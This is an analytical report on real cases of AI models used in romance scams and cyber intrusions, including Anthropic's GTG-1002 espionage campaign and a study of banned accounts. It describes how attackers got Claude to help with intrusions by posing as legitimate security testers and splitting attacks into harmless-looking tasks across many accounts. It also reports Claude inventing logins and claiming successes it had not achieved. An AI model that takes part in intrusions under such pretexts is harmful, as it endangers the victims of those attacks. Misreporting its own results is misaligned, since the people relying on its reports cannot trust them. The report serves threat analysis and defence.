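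A "mentor" then took over and pressed the target to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. Finally, the scammers invented fees to extract one larger payment, and seem to have blocked the target once he had paid as much as he could. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim's status and the amount they hoped to take at the end.

The "False Witness" operation, described in the same report, used less automation. Its operators posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages to and from their targets, but also to produce fake credentials, including a New York State Bar Association membership card.

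OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network in which people were still typing requests into ChatGPT. The network, probably in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet, ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

| Case | Ping | Zing | Sting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | Automated feed and invented likes | Mostly Claude, some real people | Automated sale of coins |
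| "Date Bait" | Paid ads leading to a chatbot | Automated messages and people using ChatGPT | People |
| "False Witness" | Ads and posts made with ChatGPT | People, mostly translating with ChatGPT | People |
| Poipet network | People using ChatGPT | People using ChatGPT | People using ChatGPT |

The studio could automate the sting, the stage when a scam takes the victim's money, because its users were buying coins in an app. Nobody had to persuade them to make a bank transfer or answer their doubts about a fake investment, and each payment was presumably much smaller.

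Losses in the OpenAI cases are hard to establish. The "Date Bait" scammers appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI based these figures on what the scammers typed into its models and could not verify them.

### Why people still do the typing

Most of the work in a romance scam is writing messages, so it should be easy to automate. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one Myanmar division with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust, largely by following scripts. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. Insiders considered that stage too important to automate, since one mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

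All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, typically by copying and pasting. Some described small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once, but none reported a scam that ran automatically from start to finish. The main obstacle was that API calls still cost more than trafficked workers.

The Poipet case is consistent with this. OpenAI found that users in the network kept records of workers' debts, fines and pay deductions, and that some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. A scam company that pays its workers little or nothing saves less by replacing them with AI. The dating-app studio paid its workers for each message and call, so it had more reason to use Claude for most of the conversation.

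Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the trust-building well enough. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners they believed were human, one of whom was an automated agent built on Claude and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

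The comparison with human scammers is weak. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had six hours of training, whereas a real scammer might have months of practice. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while real victims have no such obligation. The trial is better evidence that an agent can keep up a friendly human persona for a week, and GTG-15001 has since run thousands of such personas at once.

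In a 2025 public report, Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found little use of generative AI in romance scams. It has since seen scammers use AI-generated text and images more often, including to create detailed fake personas.

### People who check for scams

People also use chatbots to protect themselves from scams. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT was being used to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* gives part of the basis for this estimate, putting "scam checks" at around 15 million messages a month worldwide. It attributes the ratio to Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI threat investigator, and states it as three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer. According to Dreazen (2025), in *Event Recap*, Stubbs put it at a public event as three scam-detection interactions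 for every attempted misuse. The three versions count different things, only the first includes "up to", and none includes an explanation of how OpenAI counted scammers' use of ChatGPT.

Scammers' requests are much harder to count than scam checks, because many are translations, which fall into OpenAI's "gray zone". If OpenAI missed many of them, the true ratio of checks to scammers' requests is lower than three to one. The ratio also doesn't compare benefit with harm, since one scam message can go to thousands of people and a message someone checks may be genuine.

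If both sides of the ratio count messages, 15 million checks a month imply at least five million messages a month from scammers using ChatGPT. The dating-app studio alone was running at about that rate on Claude. OpenAI's estimate covers only ChatGPT, so it leaves out scams run through the API.

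## The 2025 espionage campaign with four to six human decisions

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, most calls to Claude followed from the result of an earlier call, whereas users of the dating apps triggered many of the calls by sending messages. The campaign's operators stepped in at a few points to approve the next stage. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. The fullest account is Anthropic's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic also published a shorter post under the same title.

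### Targets, timing and attribution

The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give a number. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, which would mean three to five organisations.

Some accounts make the campaign sound bigger. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by reporting at least 30 breached organisations, but most of the attempts failed. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a hearing on 17 December 2025, Representative Seth Magaziner calls the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States. Anthropic has not published the victims'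 names or countries. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies what AI models can do, described the targets as foreign governments and global companies in a written statement, which follows Google's *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025) in the committee's file.

According to Graham's statement, Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some of the accounts could therefore have been active for more than three weeks.

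Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but the November report does not explain why. Graham later cited as evidence the network the group used to disguise its connections, and targets that matched known Chinese interests. He also said the operators kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that they mostly worked from nine to six and never at weekends. He said he could not disclose all the evidence.

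Although people had not typed most of the requests, the activity kept to office hours, probably because it soon stopped when nobody was there to approve the next stage. If the campaign had needed no people, Claude could have run it around the clock, including during lunch breaks and weekends.

### The six phases

The operators first built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program divided an attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and used the results to set further tasks. It recorded each attack's progress so work could continue over several days. Most of the other software was freely available and familiar to security professionals. Klein said building the program was the hardest part of the system, and that people had to do it.

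| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target selection | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Surveyed the target's systems | Whether and how to go further |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Found and tested a weakness, then wrote up the result | Whether to break in |
| 4. Stolen logins | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, and on which sensitive systems |
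| 5. Data collection | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the whole attack | Nothing that Anthropic reports |

In the first phase, the operators entered a target into the program and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate. Claude then surveyed several targets at once, keeping the information about each one separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the most valuable systems. Klein said that Claude returned its findings to a person at this stage and tested the target's defences only after that person had reviewed them.

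By partway through the third phase, Claude had found a weakness, prepared a way to exploit it and checked that the exploit would work. An operator then read its report and approved the attack, which Claude carried out. Once inside, Claude gathered logins and tested where they worked. The operators reviewed the logins and decided whether Claude could use them to reach further systems.

Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted records and identified the proprietary information in them. An operator approved the final selection. In the report's example, however, Claude downloads the data before the operator reviews it, so the approval may have affected what the group kept more than it affected what Claude copied.

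Claude's written records let another operator take over an attack or resume it after a break. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group handed its access to other teams for long-term use once the first operators had the intelligence they wanted.

### Counting the decisions

The figure of four to six human decisions comes from the Anthropic post, which gives the number as "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report gives no count but clearly names four decisions: choosing the target, moving to exploitation, using the stolen logins and deciding what data to take. Reviewing the reconnaissance and approving access to sensitive systems would bring the total to six.

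Anthropic uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single target. The narrower meaning better fits the figure of four to six critical human decisions per campaign, because the report describes operators beginning "campaigns" by entering a target. If all 30 attacks had run to the end, the operators would have made 120 to 180 such decisions. Most attacks failed along the way, so the real number was lower, but almost certainly far more than six.

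The count also covers only critical decisions, not smaller interventions such as correcting a mistake or restarting a stalled task. Anthropic has not published how often these happened.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic also says that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but it has defined the work in several ways. Its report applies the figure to "tactical work" and estimates the human contribution at 10 to 20% of total effort. The post applies it to the whole campaign, and Graham's written statement applies it to the campaign's tasks. In his spoken testimony, Graham called it the share of the work that people previously had to do.

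These measures could give quite different results. If Claude did 85 of 100 tasks, the campaign was 85% automated by task count, even if the other 15 required most of the skill.

Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace of the activity, the volume of requests and the patterns in them. It also noticed that Claude took in a lot of data and wrote comparatively little, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. This is good evidence that nobody typed most of the requests, but weaker evidence for a percentage of total effort, because Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude. Much of the work of building the program, choosing targets and checking results may not appear in its records.

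Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Ten people out of eleven is 91%, close to the top of Anthropic's range, but the two estimates probably don't confirm each other because Graham used the percentage to illustrate the comparison with a team.

The Anthropic report gives times for both Claude and the operator in two examples. The last column below shows the operator's share of the combined time, calculated from these times.

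| Example | Claude's work | Human review | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% |

The top of each range combines the shortest run with the longest review. If short runs had short reviews and long runs had long ones, the human share was about 3 to 5%, well below the 10 to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to people.

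Both figures can be right, because elapsed time differs from effort. Claude's hours include time spent waiting for other software to finish, and the attack depends on judgements the operator makes in a few minutes. Several attacks also ran at once. Suppose an operator supervised ten parallel three-hour runs and spent ten minutes reviewing each one. The human share of each run would be about 5%, but the operator would have been busy for an hour and 40 minutes of those three hours. Neither example includes the time people spent building the program.

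### A correction about speed

Anthropic originally wrote in its post that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, the day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note about the correction. The original rate was at least hundreds of times too high.

The full report gives the lower rate but still calls it "physically impossible", presumably for people working by hand. The rate is ordinary for software and shows only that a program was sending the requests. The dating-app network averaged about two messages a second for two weeks, and at three requests a second the garden shop's 12,000 calls would take a little over an hour.

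### Why single tasks looked legitimate

Many companies pay security specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. They do much the same work as intruders, often with the same software, and the main difference is that they have permission. A request to a model doesn't show whether the sender has permission. The GTG-1002 operators took advantage of this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

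Dividing the attack into small tasks made the claim easier to believe. Each copy of Claude received a routine technical job without anything that showed its purpose. The group also used many accounts for different parts of attacks on different targets. Anyone at Anthropic who read only one request and its reply would have had no more context than Claude did.

At the December hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Magaziner asked whether the attackers had in effect told Claude that they wanted help protecting themselves. Graham said this was part of what happened and one of the key issues with cybersecurity. Magaziner then suggested that any request for help finding weaknesses should be flagged immediately. That would also flag requests from the people responsible for protecting a system, who need to find its weaknesses before an intruder does. Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president,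 told the hearing that defenders should use this type of automation to find and repair the same flaws.

Anthropic reported that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained over time. One of the company's automated systems, which include classifiers, flagged the activity, and human investigators then worked out what was happening. Asked why this had taken about two weeks, Graham said the attackers had disguised their connections, split the work into harmless-looking parts and told a false story about security testing.

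### Invented results

Claude also gave its operators false information. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Sometimes it reported success when it had failed. Anthropic's accounts differ on how often this happened. Its post says that Claude "occasionally" invented logins, while Graham's statement says that the models "frequently" hallucinated, or made things up. The full report says that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" fabricated data.

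The operators therefore had to check everything Claude claimed to have found. Anthropic said this took time and made the campaign less effective, and it considered the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It did not publish an error rate or estimate how many hours the checking took.

The review times in the two examples seem too short for careful checking. An operator can find out in a few minutes whether a login works, but could hardly verify six hours of data analysis in 20 minutes. Either the examples leave out some of the checking or the operators often accepted Claude's reports without much scrutiny.

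False results matter less in some kinds of automated abuse than in intrusions. The French article network could publish a story with invented details, and readers might never notice. But an intruder can't get in with a password that doesn't work, and wastes effort trying to exploit a vulnerability that doesn't exist. The decision points in GTG-1002 gave the operators control over risky steps, and probably also let them catch mistakes before the next phase.

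### The extortion case of summer 2025

Klein told CyberScoop that misuse of Claude had become steadily more automated during 2025. In March, attackers were copying text from chatbot conversations to build malware or write phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, attackers used it to write attack software faster. He called the September campaign the most autonomous misuse the company had seen.

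A criminal case from that summer came between these stages. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes how one person used Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims. The operation, GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware gangs do. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic's November report dates its findings on the case to June, and The Hacker News dates the disruption to July.

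In November, Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as an escalation from the extortion case it had reported in August, in which it said people had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Its August account had instead emphasised how much Claude decided. The criminal had supplied written guidance, but Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks, which data to steal and how to word the threats. Claude also analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

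These descriptions are compatible if the first describes how often a person stepped in and the second describes what that person left to Claude. The extortionist apparently directed the work throughout but let Claude make some of the most important choices. The espionage group stepped in much less often, and kept the choice of targets and the final decision on stolen data for itself. GTG-1002 was more automated in that people intervened less often, but the decisions Claude made were not clearly more important.

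The espionage campaign was more automated than the extortionist's but had fewer known victims. The extortionist may have compromised 17 organisations, compared with a handful for the espionage group. This isn't a fair test of the two methods, because the extortionist looked for easy targets, while the spies chose theirs for intelligence value and probably faced better defences.

### The dispute over the report

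Several security researchers criticised Anthropic's account within days, mainly because nobody outside the company could check it. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own systems, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence. According to The Stack, a specialist who uses the name djnn made a similar criticism in stronger language and asked how an organisation was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network.

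Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Graham later said the recipients included other AI developers. This private sharing answers part of the complaint, but it does not help organisations outside those agreements or let independent researchers test Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic has since published more, including a section of indicators for a Russian espionage group in its September 2026 report.

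The Stack compared the report unfavourably with one that the security company Volexity published in October. Volexity included indicators for a group believed to have links to China and concluded that the group was using language models. It inferred this from the pace and variety of the attacks and from some nonsensical decisions in them. Anthropic, by contrast, could see requests to the model but might see little of what happened to the victims. A convincing public account of a campaign like GTG-1002 would ideally combine both kinds of evidence.

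Critics also questioned whether the attacks were new. Beaumont noted that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that ways of detecting them already existed. Daniel Card, another security professional, complained that many organisations still neglect basic protections and lose to attackers with simple scripts. Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods.

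Anthropic claims that the way Claude coordinated the work was new. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, agreed in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. He called the attacks themselves trivial but found it alarming that the AI had largely organised them. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had already built a similar system that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. GTG-1002 was apparently the first known case of a state using such a system successfully.

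Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but pointed out that the report doesn't show which tasks Claude accelerated and which ordinary software could have done just as well. Anthropic has not published a comparison that would settle this. A fixed script can scan thousands of systems without a language model, so the number of systems scanned is not good evidence of what Claude added. Claude's more likely contribution was interpreting unfamiliar results and choosing the next step, though its invented findings reduced the benefit.

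Other critics doubted how autonomous the campaign was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that it looked like "a hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions. She found the 90% figure hard to believe and thought existing software could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. He was still concerned because ready-made AI tools make espionage easier for more groups.

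In its post, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein, who works at Anthropic, was more cautious. He told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and still needed a human operator, which is close to Mitrokotsa's description. The two sides agree that Claude did most of the routine work and that people approved the main steps, so much of the disagreement is about whether to call that autonomy. They differ more on the percentage, and Anthropic has not published the data behind it.

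The group's choice of Claude puzzled some observers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that a Chinese state group would have been safer with a private model, since an American developer was likely to notice the activity. She suggested that the group wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. But the group tried to disguise its connections and spread its work over many accounts, which counts against this idea. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that the group probably chose Claude for its coding and agent abilities.

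Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so he also had an interest in the outcome. But Anthropic did use the case in a policy debate when Graham cited it in his testimony to support restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's interest in the policy is a reason to want independent confirmation of the attribution. No government intelligence agency had publicly provided any when SC Media discussed it.

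## Intrusion campaigns disclosed in 2026

In GTG-1002, Claude needed an operator's approval before the riskiest phases of an attack. In the intrusion cases disclosed in 2026, people more often wrote the instructions beforehand, chose the targets and came back for the results. Anthropic wrote in its September report that the approach it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It spread partly because anyone can now download ready-made software for running attacks with agents.

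### Two espionage groups

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Microsoft had already investigated the part of the campaign aimed at hotel guests and tied it to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. A second company had therefore reached a similar conclusion from its own investigation, which was not the case for GTG-1002.

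Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. It must have defined a target narrowly, because in the same case study it describes scans of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. The group copied email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole a complete software kit for a military drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

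Agents handled much of the preparation, sent the phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software began to detect the group's tools, agents revised them without waiting for a person. Anthropic thinks attackers who work this way could, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond.

The operator mainly stepped in to adjust the stored instructions when a workflow needed refining. Anthropic places the campaign only partway along its range of autonomy because a person made each targeting decision, although it also mentions scheduled jobs that maintained the group's stolen access and collected victims' files with nobody involved. These descriptions are compatible if people picked each victim and then left the routine work to run.

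GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group with thirteen collection agents, probably worked from Changsha in Hunan province. Two of its operators were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations worldwide. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

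Much of this group's work continued while its operators were away. The thirteen agents collected material including public American military and government pages, such as contract notices. Another program summarised this material and scored it in the style of an intelligence report. Other agents searched widely used security and network products for unknown flaws, and one of these workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some may not have been real, given how often Claude overstated its findings in GTG-1002, but in its own lab the group confirmed several flaws in one major security product.

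People mostly developed the system, read its output and took over during intrusions. Anthropic writes that people did this hands-on work only against victims in China, although their agents looked for targets worldwide. If that is literally true, agents rather than people retrieved the Southeast Asian citizens' records. Anthropic doesn't describe how that theft happened.

### Extortionists and a lone activist

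GTG-50014 covers several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. Anthropic found that agents did nearly all of this work.

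The affiliates typically gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and let it work out how each system was organised. Anthropic believes the affiliates often didn't understand those systems themselves. In one case, an affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Other victims included an airline, where the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data. The affiliates handled the business side themselves. They posted the technology provider's data on a public website to pressure it into paying a ransom. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies it had broken into and extorted.

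GTG-50029 was one French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacker tracked 42 targets, gained internal access to at least 14, and ran the campaign on other customers' stolen API keys. The stolen material included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications, some of them from minors. One breach exposed about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

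The hacktivist combined some of this material with older leaks in a dark web search service that let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. Claude helped write the software, and Anthropic called the case one of the clearest it had seen of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy. The decision to publish the names was political, and Anthropic reported nothing to suggest that the hacktivist left it to an agent.

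A lone attacker with this reach was not new in 2026, since the extortionist of summer 2025 had worked on a similar scale.

| Case | Organisations targeted | Known breaches | Most automated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | About 30 | A handful | Attack phases between approvals |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 | At least 8 | Scheduled collection from victims' accounts |
| GTG-10007 | About 50 | At least 3 | Scheduled collection from websites |
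| GTG-50014 | No total published | Several companies, plus many of their customers | Data theft lasting hours or days |
| GTG-50029 | 42 | At least 14 | Attacks on several victims at once |

These figures are a poor basis for comparing success rates. A "target" may be an organisation that an agent scanned once or one that a person spent weeks attacking, and a small think tank is probably easier to break into than a defence ministry.

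### What Google saw

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google considered this a clear sign of automation. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI, but did not link it to particular victims.

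The same report describes a suspected Chinese group that used agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for running agents, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a running record of what it had learned about the target and used it to choose the next tool. Google described searches for weaknesses but not a completed break-in, and wrote only that the combination "suggests a transition" towards work with minimal human oversight.

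In one of Google's later cases, agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In November, Google reported an intrusion that its analysts believe is the first with no human in the loop at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). A system of several agents looked for weaknesses in widely used software and exploited them automatically. Victim data on a server used in the operation pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Russian-language comments in the code suggested that the operators spoke Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

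Anthropic had already described agents that attacked several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision, so Google's claim to a first depends on its case having had no supervision at all. The claim also covers only the intrusion itself. People still had to build the system and supply it with API keys, and someone presumably planned to use the data. Because the system ran partly on models hosted on the attackers' own machines, no developer could have seen all of its requests.

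Unattended attacks can also be clumsy. Google's analysts found that the tools used in them sacrificed stealth for speed and left obvious traces. After a software project fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic attached two caveats to its account of growing autonomy. The first is that people remained heavily involved in the decisions that mattered most to them: choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money.

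Operators have practical reasons to choose targets, review results and set extortion demands themselves. Choosing a company may take a person a minute, while an agent can spend hours inside its systems, so automating the choice saves little time. A wrong choice could also waste the whole attack. Reviewing the results lets the operator catch successes the agent has made up, and extortion requires someone to judge how much a frightened company will pay.

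However, attackers are choosing their targets less specifically. In three cases, people still decided what kind of victim they wanted, but software increasingly found the individual ones. In one of GTG-10007's workflows, people set the general field, and each round of scanning added new targets to the next. Agents working for GTG-20006 drew up lists of people and organisations for phishing, though a person decided whom to attack. The ShinyHunters affiliates sometimes pointed Claude at a whole set of targets at once.

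An operation's autonomy also does not show how much harm it did. Anthropic wrote that several of the most serious breaches in its report came from operations "where a human directed every step", but did not identify them. By contrast, GTG-10007's collection agents ran on a schedule without human involvement, and much of what they gathered was already public. A rating based only on how few decisions humans made would rank those agents above a spy who personally guides Claude through a ministry's email.

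Autonomy mainly affects an attacker's costs. Suppose breaking into a small firm brings in $2,000 on average and takes 100 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour. The attacker would lose $3,000. If agents cut the human work to five hours and cost $200 to run, the same break-in makes a profit of $1,550. The firm loses no more than it would have lost before, but thousands of similar firms are now worth attacking. Anthropic expects this shift to encourage more attacks, with less attention to each.

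The separation therefore holds better for a single breach than for crime as a whole, because autonomy can greatly increase the number of victims, and so the total harm, without changing the damage to each victim.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show how common this kind of automation is, and Martin pointed out that Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures for the scale of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) had partly filled this gap in June by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All three authors work at Anthropic.

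The company's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected banned accounts with enough detail about the activity to classify it, rather than taking a random sample of all those banned.

The study summarized what each account had done, extracted the attack techniques from each summary, and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. The study recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

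The accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these numbers are so close, the researchers probably counted each technique about once per account, however often the account used it. If so, a person who asked for one piece of malware would count the same in that category as a program that requested a thousand. The study is better suited to showing what kinds of help attackers wanted than how many API calls they made.

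Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, with 560 (67%) using it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a network the attacker has already entered. The methods were mostly familiar. TechTarget reported that uncommon techniques made up less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in an earlier version of the data, which Anthropic analysed with the telecoms company Verizon.

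### How much of it was automated

The closest figure for the share of actors who used AI agentically is 80%, the proportion who misused Claude Code. This is not the share who automated an attack, because it includes both someone who leaves Claude Code working inside a victim's network overnight and someone who has it write a malicious program, reads the result and asks for changes.

Even if all 54 accounts linked to lateral movement worked through Claude Code, they would make up only about 8% of its misusers. The other 92% may or may not have automated other tasks, and some accounts outside the 80% could have run pipelines through the API, so the true share of automated misuse could be higher or lower than 80%.

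The classification method also makes automation hard to count. ATT&CK has entries for individual techniques, but none for an agent that connects them and decides what to do next. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors in the data used a similar number, and several low-risk actors used more. GTG-1002 was unusual in how its operators combined the techniques, which ATT&CK does not record. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

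### How the study scored risk

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Intent, technical skill, links to known attackers and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help cause the harm, and which interface the actor used |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

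Cybersecurity risk formulas traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they wanted the score to remain useful when one part is missing. An actor with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and no known victim would score 60 under their method and zero under multiplication. As a result, the score measures how much attention a case deserves but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 received the full 100 points even though most of its attacks failed.

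Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. Accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill was a much weaker marker. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

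These results support Anthropic's view that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but they depend on skill ratings that Claude assigned based on the actors' prompts and tools. An expert who gives an agent short instructions and leaves it to work may be rated below a beginner who writes long prompts.

Accounts that used only chat, only the API or only agentic tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is surprising because API and agentic tool use add the most interface points to the score. Either those points carry little weight or the chat users scored higher on something else. The comparison groups may also have been small, since only about 166 of the 832 accounts did not misuse Claude Code.

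In the study, the share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers, or investigated them more thoroughly, more would have entered the sample even if the population of attackers had not changed. A move from chat to Claude Code would also have raised the scores. However, the researchers have some evidence of a real change, because recorded use of Claude for finding valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

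### What banned accounts cannot show

The sample of banned accounts contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so it omits anyone who ran a model privately from the start. If careful attackers are harder to catch, the study also underestimates attackers' skill. Its requirement for detail excludes others, because an actor whom Anthropic banned after a few requests would have left little to classify. The same is probably true of a customer with zero data retention.

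The study also doesn't compare the 832 accounts with all the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, or with all the company's customers, so it can't show what fraction of either group was involved in automated attacks. The published percentages describe the mix of actors within a selected group, and that mix could become more dangerous even if the total number of actors fell. The percentages by themselves therefore can't establish one of the study's main findings, that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing.

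An account isn't always a separate attacker. GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts, and several members of another group might share one. The study mostly uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. If large groups tend to use more accounts, they count for more in the percentages.

Because the 6.5% figure for lateral movement measures only the use of Claude, it also leaves out anyone who had Claude write the malware and then moved through the victim's network by hand or with another company's model. It therefore doesn't show how many of the 832 actors got that far.

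### Where the cases and the counts diverge

The typical banned attacker in the study used Claude more for programming than for carrying out break-ins. The tactics covering lateral movement, data theft, gaining higher privileges and final damage together made up just 8.7% of all observations. The September case studies give the impression that attackers now commonly use agents to break in, search a network and steal data. Anthropic wrote that AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in a majority of the operations described there.

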